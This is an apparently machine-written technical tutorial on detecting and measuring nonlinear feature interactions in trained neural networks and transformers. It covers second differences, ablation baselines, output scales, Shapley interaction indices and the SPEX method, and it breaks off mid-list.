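# Explaining nonlinear feature interactions in trained neural networks

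## Features, nonlinear layers and what counts as an interaction

A feature interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several features and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that switching on one feature of a neural network raises an output by 2, switching on another raises it by 3, and switching on both raises it by 9. The separate effects add up to 5, so the interaction has size 4. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) give the example of the idiom "break a leg", whose meaning is not the sum of the meanings of "break", "a" and "leg".

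Explaining such interactions is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines a trained network's internals to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Many of the field's methods are additive, meaning they split the network's internal state into parts and credit each part with a share of the output. This works when the parts act separately, but often they don't. A stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer, so a deep network can do things a linear model can't only because of its nonlinear steps, and features can affect one another in those steps.

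### Where a transformer is nonlinear

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on, layer by layer. The numbers at any stage are its activations, and a list of $d$ of them is a vector, a point in $d$-dimensional space. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input, computes something, and adds the result back in, so that after $\ell$ layers

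$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with. A last linear map turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. So far everything is addition. The nonlinearity comes from four operations along the way.

One nonlinearity is the activation function in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ at each token position separately. Each row of $W_1$ defines a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the residual stream $h$, adds a bias and applies $\sigma$. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise. The weighted sum combines features before $\sigma$ is applied, so two features together can push a neuron over a threshold that neither reaches alone.

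Attention layers carry information between tokens, and they contain two more of the four nonlinear operations. The first is the query-key product, $x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s$ (up to a constant scale), with which each attention head scores every pair of positions. Here $x_t$ is the vector at the destination and $x_s$ the vector at the source, so features at one position multiply features at the other. The second is the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The attention weights for each destination therefore sum to 1, and raising one source's score lowers the weights of all the others. The head then copies a linear function of each source vector to the destination, in proportion to its weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separate from what it copies, and that the head is linear when the attention weights are held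 fixed.

The last of the four, normalisation, is easy to forget. It rescales the residual stream vector before a layer takes it in, typically by subtracting the vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The divisor depends on everything in the vector. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, arguing that it folds into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes the same approximation "for a fixed input". That qualification matters because an interaction is a comparison between several inputs or internal states.

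### Features as directions

Neurons in language models usually don't stand for a single property of the input, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually look for features as directions in activation space instead. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear when each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The standard example is word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They add that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to vector is linear. Knowing that a representation is linear therefore doesn't tell us how the network computed the features or what later layers do with them.

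A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are *nearly* at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere, meaning that one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. Sparse features, which are rarely active, seldom interfere with each other, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove the small errors that remain.

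Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks. They trained a small ReLU network to recover five synthetic features from a two-dimensional bottleneck. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, no longer at right angles. In a version with 20 features and 5 dimensions, features first shared dimensions in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions along one line. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can mix concepts for other reasons and feature-finding methods can return interpretable features even without superposition.

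Three such methods recur in this field, and they differ in what they reconstruct.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation vector $h$. It computes feature activations $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$ and rebuilds $h$ as $W_{dec}z$ plus a constant. The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than $h$. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of $z$, and the second penalty drives most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a candidate feature direction.

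A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's *output* from the layer's *input*, so it can stand in for the layer. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) tested whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than SAE features. They took 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model and judged each feature without knowing which kind it was. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

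A crosscoder reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features, with a separate decoder for each layer. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. The crosscoder reached a clearly lower loss when the total number of features was equal, but at large budgets it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

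In their standard forms, all three reconstruct activations by adding up feature directions, though some newer decoders also include products of features. These sums leave out how features combine to produce other features. Lindsey and colleagues motivate crosscoders with a hypothetical case in which two features sit in the residual stream and a pair of MLP layers combines them by an "and" into a third. Separate SAEs for each layer would list 13 features, most of them duplicates, while an ideal crosscoder would list three. The crosscoder's list still wouldn't include the fact that the third feature is the "and" of the other two.

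### The second difference

Let $f$ be any output of interest, and let each of two features be on or off. The interaction between them is

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

This second difference is the joint effect, $f(\text{both}) - f(\text{neither})$, minus the two separate effects, each measured from the same starting point. For vector outputs, Singhvi and colleagues divide the length of the second difference by the length of the output with nothing removed. The result depends on what "off" means, which output $f$ is and which directions count as features, all of which the experimenter has to choose.

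A simple example is a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with inputs 0 or 1. The sum inside the ReLU is $-1$ with both inputs off, 0 with one on and 1 with both on, so the output is 1 only when both are on. The neuron therefore computes a logical AND, and the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. An OR would output 0 with both inputs off and 1 otherwise, giving an interaction of $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. A negative value means that the two features' joint effect is less than the sum of their separate effects.

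The table applies the formula to this neuron and to miniature versions of the other mechanisms above.

| What $f$ is | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Query-key score, one feature at each position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax weight on a source; each feature adds 2 to its score | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
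| First feature's strength after normalisation | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| First feature of an antipodal pair, recovered by ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the softmax row, the softmax is over the source and one other position, whose score stays at 0. The two features add linearly to the score but still interact in the weight, because the weight cannot exceed 1. The normalisation row shows a vector divided by its length. The vector has a constant component and two features, each of size 1 and all at right angles. The features still interact, because each one lengthens the vector and so shrinks the other. In the last row, the two features share one dimension with opposite signs, so the network recovers the first as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Recovery is perfect when only one feature is active and fails when both are. Superposition causes this interaction, which the task does not require.

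In the second row, the neuron is nonlinear but the interaction is zero because all four inputs fall on the straight part of the ReLU. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) states more generally that if the rest of the network is affine (linear plus a constant) over the states under test, the effects of SAE features must add. A nonzero interaction therefore proves some nonlinearity, but a nonlinear function need not have interactions. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ curves everywhere, but its two inputs never interact because each is squared separately before they are added.

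Three features can also have a joint effect that no pair accounts for. The third-order interaction is

$$f(123) - f(12) - f(13) - f(23) + f(1) + f(2) + f(3) - f(\text{none}),$$

where $f(12)$ means that features 1 and 2 are on and 3 is off. It equals the second difference for one pair measured with the remaining feature on, minus the same difference measured with that feature off. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which fires only when all three inputs are on, the triple interaction is 1, while no pair interacts as long as the third input is off. With a bias of $-1$ instead, each pair has an interaction of 1. Pairs alone would then predict an output of 3 for all three together. The neuron gives 2, and the triple term is $-1$.

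Interactions can be defined in the same way for any number of features, but there are soon too many to measure them all. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer, which gives about 13.4 billion pairs and more than 700 trillion triples in one layer. Only a small fraction of features is active on any one token, which greatly reduces the number of interactions to measure, but anyone studying a large model still has to decide which ones to look for.

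### Derivatives and the Jacobian

When features vary continuously, the two switches become steps of size $a$ in $x_1$ and $b$ in $x_2$. For a smooth function, the second difference divided by $ab$ approaches the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$ as both steps shrink to zero. For the product $x_1x_2$, this derivative is 1 everywhere. Interactions among three features correspond to mixed third derivatives in the same way.

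A ReLU's slope is constant on each side of its bend, so the mixed second derivative of the AND neuron is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where the whole interaction lies. To measure the interaction in a ReLU network, one needs finite steps large enough to cross the bend.

First derivatives take much less computation and are far more widely used. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer or network is the matrix of its first derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. It approximates the response to a small change $\delta$ as $f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$. This approximation is additive, so the predicted response to two changes together, $J(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$, is always $J\delta_1 + J\delta_2$. A Jacobian taken at a single point therefore cannot show an interaction, however accurate it is there.

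When both inputs to the AND neuron are off, both derivatives are 0, so neither input seems to matter. When both are on, each derivative is 1, and adding them attributes 2 units of output to the inputs, although the output is only 1. The interaction is the change in one feature's derivative as the other feature changes, so finding it requires comparing points. With $x_1$ fixed at 0.5, for example, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 when $x_2 = 0$ and 1 when $x_2 = 1$.

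Dunefsky and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a popular score that multiplies a feature's activation by the derivative of a later feature with respect to the first. Through an MLP layer, that derivative changes with the input. Suppose a test on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The test doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the later feature is inactive in some sentences where the Polish feature is active.

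### Two assumptions, and a confusion to avoid

Additive explanations of a network depend on two assumptions. The first is that the network stores its features linearly, as directions that sum to the activation vector. The second is that the features act independently, so that a nonlinear layer's output for the sum is close to the sum of its outputs for each feature alone. Interactions can undermine each assumption separately. The second fails at the AND neuron even when the neuron's inputs lie along two directions that an SAE recovers without error. Barez and colleagues treat linear storage as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list nonlinear feature interactions among the counterexamples, alongside features spread over several interacting subspaces.

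The same computation can also be described using a different set of features. If the output of the AND neuron counts as a third feature, later layers may well treat all three additively, and the interaction is then in the step that computes the third feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues similarly note that whether a stored representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

An interaction is a property of the function the network computes, whereas co-occurrence is how often two features are active together in the data. Suppose two features always appear together in a dataset, and some output is 1 when they are present and 0 when they are absent. The output could be an AND of the two features, a copy of the first, or their average. More of the same data cannot distinguish these functions. To tell them apart, one has to ablate a feature, that is, remove it or replace its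 value, and see what the network does with the other alone.

The two features of the antipodal pair interact as strongly as those of the AND neuron, but they are seldom active together, which is why they can share a line with little error. A search that starts from the pairs most often active together would rank this pair near the bottom.

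## Choosing the units, the baseline and the output before measuring

The score used to rank pairs of features by how strongly they interact depends on four choices made before measuring: the units, the values the units take when off (the baseline), the output, and the scope, meaning the prompts and the states of all the other features. Changing any one of these can change an interaction's size or sign, or eliminate it.

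### Units

Take $f = x_1x_2$, which has an interaction of 1 on inputs 0 and 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates $u = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, in which

$$f = \frac{u^2 - v^2}{2}.$$

The function still has the same value at every point, but $u$ and $v$ are now in separate terms, so their interaction is zero for steps of any size. The same rotation can also create an interaction. The function $x_1^2$ does not depend on $x_2$, but in the new coordinates it is $(u+v)^2/2$, which contains the product $uv$.

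Rotating the axes of any quadratic function to line up with the eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives removes all its pairwise interactions. But the new axes are usually mixtures that nobody can interpret, and since networks aren't quadratic, a rotation that works near one input will generally fail near another. The choice of axes still has measurable effects in real models. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* found that SAE features had more nearly additive effects than random rotations of the same subspace.

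Input tokens are the least disputable units, but each token carries many properties at once, and an interaction between two tokens doesn't show which step inside the network combined them. Neurons are axes set by the architecture, because the activation function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no axes set this way. But neurons, like tokens, often mix unrelated properties. SAE features are easier to name, but they depend on the SAE's training and leave part of the activation unexplained. Pieces of the weights, such as attention heads, are the same for every prompt, which suits claims about the model as a whole, though a single head may do different jobs on different prompts.

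A direction can also represent a property well but have little influence on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the output's sensitivity to small changes was concentrated in a median of about 23 to 47 effective directions, around 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Those directions varied with the context. A near-zero interaction between two features may therefore mean only that neither affects the output much in the prompts tested, which is a reason to report their separate effects too.

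### Baseline

The neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ is additive when each input is 0 or 1. When each input is −1 or 1, the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 2, which gives an interaction of 2. The interaction appears because the sum $x_1 + x_2$ now ranges from −2 to 2, across the bend in the ReLU at zero.

This is the situation an experimenter faces when choosing how to ablate. Suppose that each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and that both are 1 on the prompt under study. The common variants of ablation then give these results:

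| Replacement for an ablated feature | Both kept | One kept | Neither kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over the data (here also 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Values from random other inputs, averaged | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value from a chosen input with the opposite feature | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Zero ablation is the simplest variant but the hardest to justify for whole components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. Later layers may rely on a part of a head's output that barely changes between prompts, and zeroing the head removes that part too. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.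 The objection is weaker for an SAE feature, since its value is zero on most tokens.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation and resample ablation (taking the value from another input) delete only the information that varies across the chosen dataset. If every prompt in the dataset has the same grammar, these ablations won't reveal an interaction between grammatical features.

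Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm the output. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network processes the input as if it were a different one, or receives a contradictory mixture unlike anything in training. To reduce spoofing, they use optimal ablation, which replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average, found by gradient descent. They tested it on indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the name that appears only once. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the loss caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and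 17.7% of that caused by resampling. They attribute the other methods' additional loss to spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the input.

Optimal ablation complicates measuring interactions, however, because the best constant for one missing feature may not be the best when two are missing. In the example above, with squared error as the loss, the best replacement is 0 when only one feature is missing, whichever it is. When both are missing, the best replacements add up to 0.5. The measured interaction is 0 if we reuse the single-feature constants and 0.5 if we refit them for the pair.

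Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer activation patching, which takes replacement activations from a second prompt that differs in a known way. For "The Colosseum is in", activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the sentence change the language. The experimenter can choose which property to change, but the result depends on the second prompt.

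Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how strong that dependence can be. They measured the interaction between one attention head and everything that bypasses it, using four runs: a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, and two mixed runs in which the head's output comes from one prompt and the bypass from the other. The interaction equals the difference between two standard measures of the head's importance, noising and denoising. Noising measures the damage from corrupting the head in the clean run, and denoising measures the recovery from restoring it in the corrupted run. In an AND gate, for example, corrupting either input breaks the output, but restoring only one of two corrupted inputs doesn't repair it.

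On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, which keeps one name repeated. The correlation was 0.509 when the prompt used three unrelated names, which removes the repetition. One head that helps to detect the repeated name ranked second by noising with unrelated names but fell outside the top 26 with swapped names.

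For a smooth function, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write this interaction as $\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\,\delta_B$, where $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in what bypasses the head, and $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives averaged over the region between the four runs. Similar prompts make both changes small, so they tend to hide interactions. Mean ablation can't measure this interaction because no prompt produces the averaged activation, so there is no second run from which to take the bypass values. It can still measure a second difference between two specific heads by replacing each with its own mean.

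Large changes expose more of the curvature, but they can also put the network in states that natural inputs never produce. Suppose natural inputs set each feature to either 0 or 1. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ then always outputs 0. If the experimenter uses −1 as the off value, the neuron outputs 1 when both features are off and 0 otherwise, which gives an interaction of 1 through a pathway that no natural input activates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations off their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not.

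Measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones doesn't reliably identify the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, all inactive on the benchmark prompts, and recorded which interventions produced the expected answer only because of those pathways. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation identified these interventions worse than chance in every model. It is much less clear how often interventions succeed this way in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, when the search deliberately excluded the main natural directions. This neuron-range test can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range.

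When the units are input features, we must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes a marginal definition, which replaces an absent feature with values drawn from a reference distribution, from a conditional one, which averages the output over inputs that share the features still present. The two agree only when the features are independent. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, each value 0 or 1 is equally likely, and $f = x_1$. At the input where both are 1, the marginal interaction is $1 - 1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. The conditional interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The −0.5 reflects redundancy in the data, since $f$ never uses $x_2$.

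A similar choice arises when ablating SAE features. *Behavioral Compositionality* subtracts the ablated features from the original activation and leaves the rest unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. The alternative is to rebuild the activation from only the retained features. Even with all features retained, this method measures the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original model.

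### Output

Suppose a model can give only two answers, one right and one wrong, and the logit difference between them (right minus wrong) starts at −4. Two features each add 2 to this difference, so they are additive on this scale. The table converts the four states (neither feature, each one alone, and both) to other outputs, with the loss taken as minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. The last row repeats the probability calculation for a prompt where the logit difference starts at 0.

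| Output | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.280 |
| Loss | 4.018 | 2.127 | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.457 |
| Probability, starting from 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |

On the probability scale, the features seem to reinforce each other when the model's starting probability is low and to be partly redundant when it is near 0.5, although the features are the same in both rows. Measured by loss, they are partly redundant even in the low-probability case, because their separate reductions add up to 3.78 but together they reduce the loss by only 3.33. The same problem arises in statistics with yes-or-no outcomes, and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of an interaction separately for probabilities, their logarithms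 and log-odds.

For claims about mechanism, the logit difference is usually the best of these. Apart from the final normalisation, the logits are linear in the residual stream, so the scale adds little curvature. A single logit is less safe, because adding the same amount to every logit changes its value without changing any probability. Logits also show components that push an answer down, which, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes, can be invisible once the probability is near zero. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted IOI prompts by replacing a name, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the logit difference detected both of the heads known to work against the right answer, while probability detected only one. However, the logit difference may not change if a third answer overtakes both candidates.

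Probability suits claims about behaviour, since it determines how often the model produces a word. Results measured in probability should include the starting probability. Shafran and Geva found that, while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability gained through their interventions went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. The loss suits questions about how much a component matters to overall performance across a body of text, but it changes little when the model is already confident. Accuracy adds another nonlinearity, because it changes only when one answer overtakes another.

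### Scope

An interaction measured on one prompt is exact for that prompt but may not hold for others. Averaging over many prompts supports a broader claim, but it can cancel real effects. If the output is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the context sets $x_3$ to 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the first two features interact on every prompt, but their average interaction is zero. The average should therefore be reported with a measure of spread. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small hurt IOI less on average than ablating only the 26 in the known circuit, and they reported that this held on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs.

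Even on a single prompt, the interaction between two features can depend on which other features are on. In the three-input neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, the first two inputs interact only when the third is on. If the experimenter keeps the third with probability $p$, the average interaction of the first two is $p$. *Behavioral Compositionality* keeps about half the features in its main experiments, which weights every combination of the other features about equally but puts the network far from its ordinary state. Keeping three quarters leaves it closer to that state. The Shapley-based methods used for inputs weight the combinations in another way. The measured interaction also depends on how much of each feature is removed. When *Behavioral Compositionality* subtracted only half of each removed feature, the joint effects became closer to additive in eight of nine settings.

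### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for additive attributions, on the grounds that such results mean something only relative to their assumptions. A report of an interaction should state at least the following:

- The units, their location in the network, and the treatment of whatever they leave out. Without this, a second team using another SAE or another set of axes may find no interaction and have no way to tell why.
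- The on and off values, and the prompt or dataset that supplied them. If these are missing, the same pair can score 0 in one study and 2 in another, as the ReLU neuron does.
- The output, with all four values behind the second difference as well as the result. An unexplained change of sign between doubtful and confident prompts is a typical symptom of a missing scale or starting point.
- The prompts, and the spread of the interaction across them. An average near zero is otherwise ambiguous between no interaction and opposite ones.
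- The state of the other features, or the weights given to their subsets. When a report leaves this out, a pair that interacts in one experiment can look additive in the next because a third feature was off.

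## Finding which inputs interact

Researchers find interactions among a language model's inputs by masking some of them, running the model and comparing the outputs. These inputs can be words, sentences, retrieved documents or image patches. Masking usually means replacing an input with a placeholder token, which has the drawbacks of any baseline.

Suppose a sentiment model scores "not good" at −2. The score is −1 with "good" masked, 2 with "not" masked, and 0 with both masked. The interaction is $-2 - (-1) - 2 + 0 = -3$.

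The most common explanation of such a prediction is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and gives each word a single number. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added. "Not" changes the score by −1 if it comes first and by −4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −2.5. "Good" changes it by 2 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to the correct total of −2, but the interaction isn't visible in them because each word receives half of the −3 on top of its separate effect. A model in which "not" always contributed −2.5 and "good" always contributed 0.5 would have the same Shapley values but no interaction.

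Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove that Shapley values can reliably settle hypotheses about a model only when the model has no feature interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, Shapley values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. They note that the gap between the two kinds of model is large in language and vision.

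### Three interaction indices

In a longer text, the second difference for a pair of words depends on which other words are present. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the words in the set $T$ are kept. The second difference for words $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

An interaction index averages this over the possible sets $T$ of other words, and the indices differ in how they weight those sets.

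Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare the indices by their axioms. Four axioms single out the Shapley value for individual inputs:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: inputs that the model treats alike get equal scores.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero, as does every set that contains it.
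- Efficiency: all the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with everything masked.

For interactions, many different indices satisfy all four, so each proposal adds a further requirement.

The *Shapley interaction index* treats the pair as one item, shuffles it among the other words, and measures the second difference with only the words that come before it. For a text of $n$ words this gives

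$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-2-|T|)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T).$$

Its extra requirement is the recursive axiom, under which the interaction between two words must equal the Shapley value of one word when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. For "not good" that is $-4 - (-1) = -3$. The index does not satisfy efficiency, because the Shapley values of the individual words already add up to the total before the pair scores are included.

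Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restore efficiency and drop the recursive axiom. The user first chooses a maximum order. If that is two, each word's score is its effect when everything else is masked, and each pair's score is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T} \frac{\Delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}},$$

which is the average second difference measured with the words that precede *both* members of the pair in a random order. The extra requirement here is the interaction distribution axiom, under which interactions above the maximum order go entirely to sets of the maximum size. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the largest sets at the expense of the smaller ones.

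*Faith-Shap* scores words and pairs of words so that, for any subset of the words, the scores inside it add up as closely as possible to the model's output for that subset. The fit is exact for the full and the empty text, and elsewhere it minimises a squared error weighted towards nearly full and nearly empty texts. Faith-Shap satisfies all four original axioms, but not the recursive or the distribution axiom.

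The table shows the three indices for "not good" and for an output that is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. The maximum order is two in both cases.

| Index | "not" | "good" | Pair | Total | Each of three words | Each of three pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −2.5 | 0.5 | −3 | −5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | 2 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
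| Faith-Shap | −1 | 2 | −3 | −2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the three-word case, the Faith-Shap scores predict the partly masked texts with half the squared error of the Shapley-Taylor scores (1/6 against 1/3). But they give each word a negative score, although no word ever lowers the output. All three indices give every pair a positive score, although no pair has any effect without the third word. An index whose maximum order is too low unavoidably spreads the effect of a larger group over smaller ones. Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap up to order $k$ is reliable only for models without interactions among more than $k$ inputs.

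### The cost of averaging

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. Measuring every pair once, with the other 98 words in place, is feasible because it takes only 5,051 runs of the model: one on the full text, 100 with one word masked and 4,950 with two masked. The indices require far more runs because they also average over which of the other words are present, and 100 words have $2^{100}$ subsets, about $10^{30}$.

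Sampling reduces the computation required. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) provides one sampling method that covers all three indices. But these methods still have to score every set up to the maximum order, which in practice limits them to about 20 inputs.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compute interactions only among the inputs with high individual scores. This works when interacting words also matter on average, but it can miss strong interactions. If each of two words alone raises the output from 0 to 1 and both together leave it at 0, their interaction is −2, but both Shapley values are 0, so neither word is selected.

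### Earlier methods

Two older methods avoid masking. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) infer interactions from the learned weights of a feedforward network. Inputs can interact only where their paths through the weight matrices meet at a nonlinear unit, so the weights along those paths indicate which inputs are likely to interact. On synthetic and real data, this method matched or beat the best existing detectors without searching through exponentially many combinations of inputs. The detected interactions describe the network as a whole, not its response to a single example. The method also doesn't carry over directly to transformers, where attention connects inputs differently for each prompt. Enouen and Liu later developed the second method, which trains additive models whose terms are explicit from the start.

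The other method, Integrated Hessians, uses derivatives. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a standard way to score individual inputs by adding up derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extended this to pairs of inputs. Integrated Hessians isn't tied to one architecture, but it relies on second derivatives, which don't capture the bend in a ReLU, so a ReLU network needs a smooth substitute for its activation function. The method also needs access to the model's gradients, whereas the later masking methods need only outputs and so also work on closed models.

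Singhvi and colleagues (2024) used a simplified Shapley-Taylor index to test whether interactions follow the structure of language. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next word from the text before it, and BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides. In sentences of up to 50 tokens, they replaced pairs of tokens with padding and measured how the predictions changed. Interactions weakened with the distance between the two tokens, and weakened sharply with their distance from the predicted word. Among pairs the same distance apart, tokens closer together in the sentence's grammatical structure interacted more, and this pattern was clearer in BERT. Tokens within the same fixed expression, such as an idiom, interacted more than average at all distances in BERT but only at longer distances in GPT-2.

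These are averages over many sentences. Because the score is a length, it can't distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that are redundant. Researchers have since applied the Shapley-Taylor index to crosscoder features inside a model.

### SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids scoring every set of inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few inputs. Finding them then resembles decoding a short message sent over a noisy channel, a problem that has efficient algorithms.

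SPEX first rewrites the output as a sum with one term for every set of words:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{m \cdot k} F(k).$$

Here $m$ is the mask, with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word masked, and $k$ marks a set of words in the same way. $m \cdot k$ counts how many words of the set are kept, and the Fourier coefficient $F(k)$ is added when that number is even and subtracted when it is odd. For "not good", the coefficients are −0.25 for the empty set, 1.25 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair. The last is a quarter of the interaction. In a longer text, a pair's coefficient is a quarter of its second difference averaged equally over all subsets of the other words.

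The search goes as follows:

1. Draw a random table of zeros and ones with eight rows and one column per word. Combining the rows in every possible way gives 256 masks. Run the model on each.
2. Transform the 256 outputs into 256 sums of coefficients. The table determines which sum each coefficient belongs to. If only a few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one of them.
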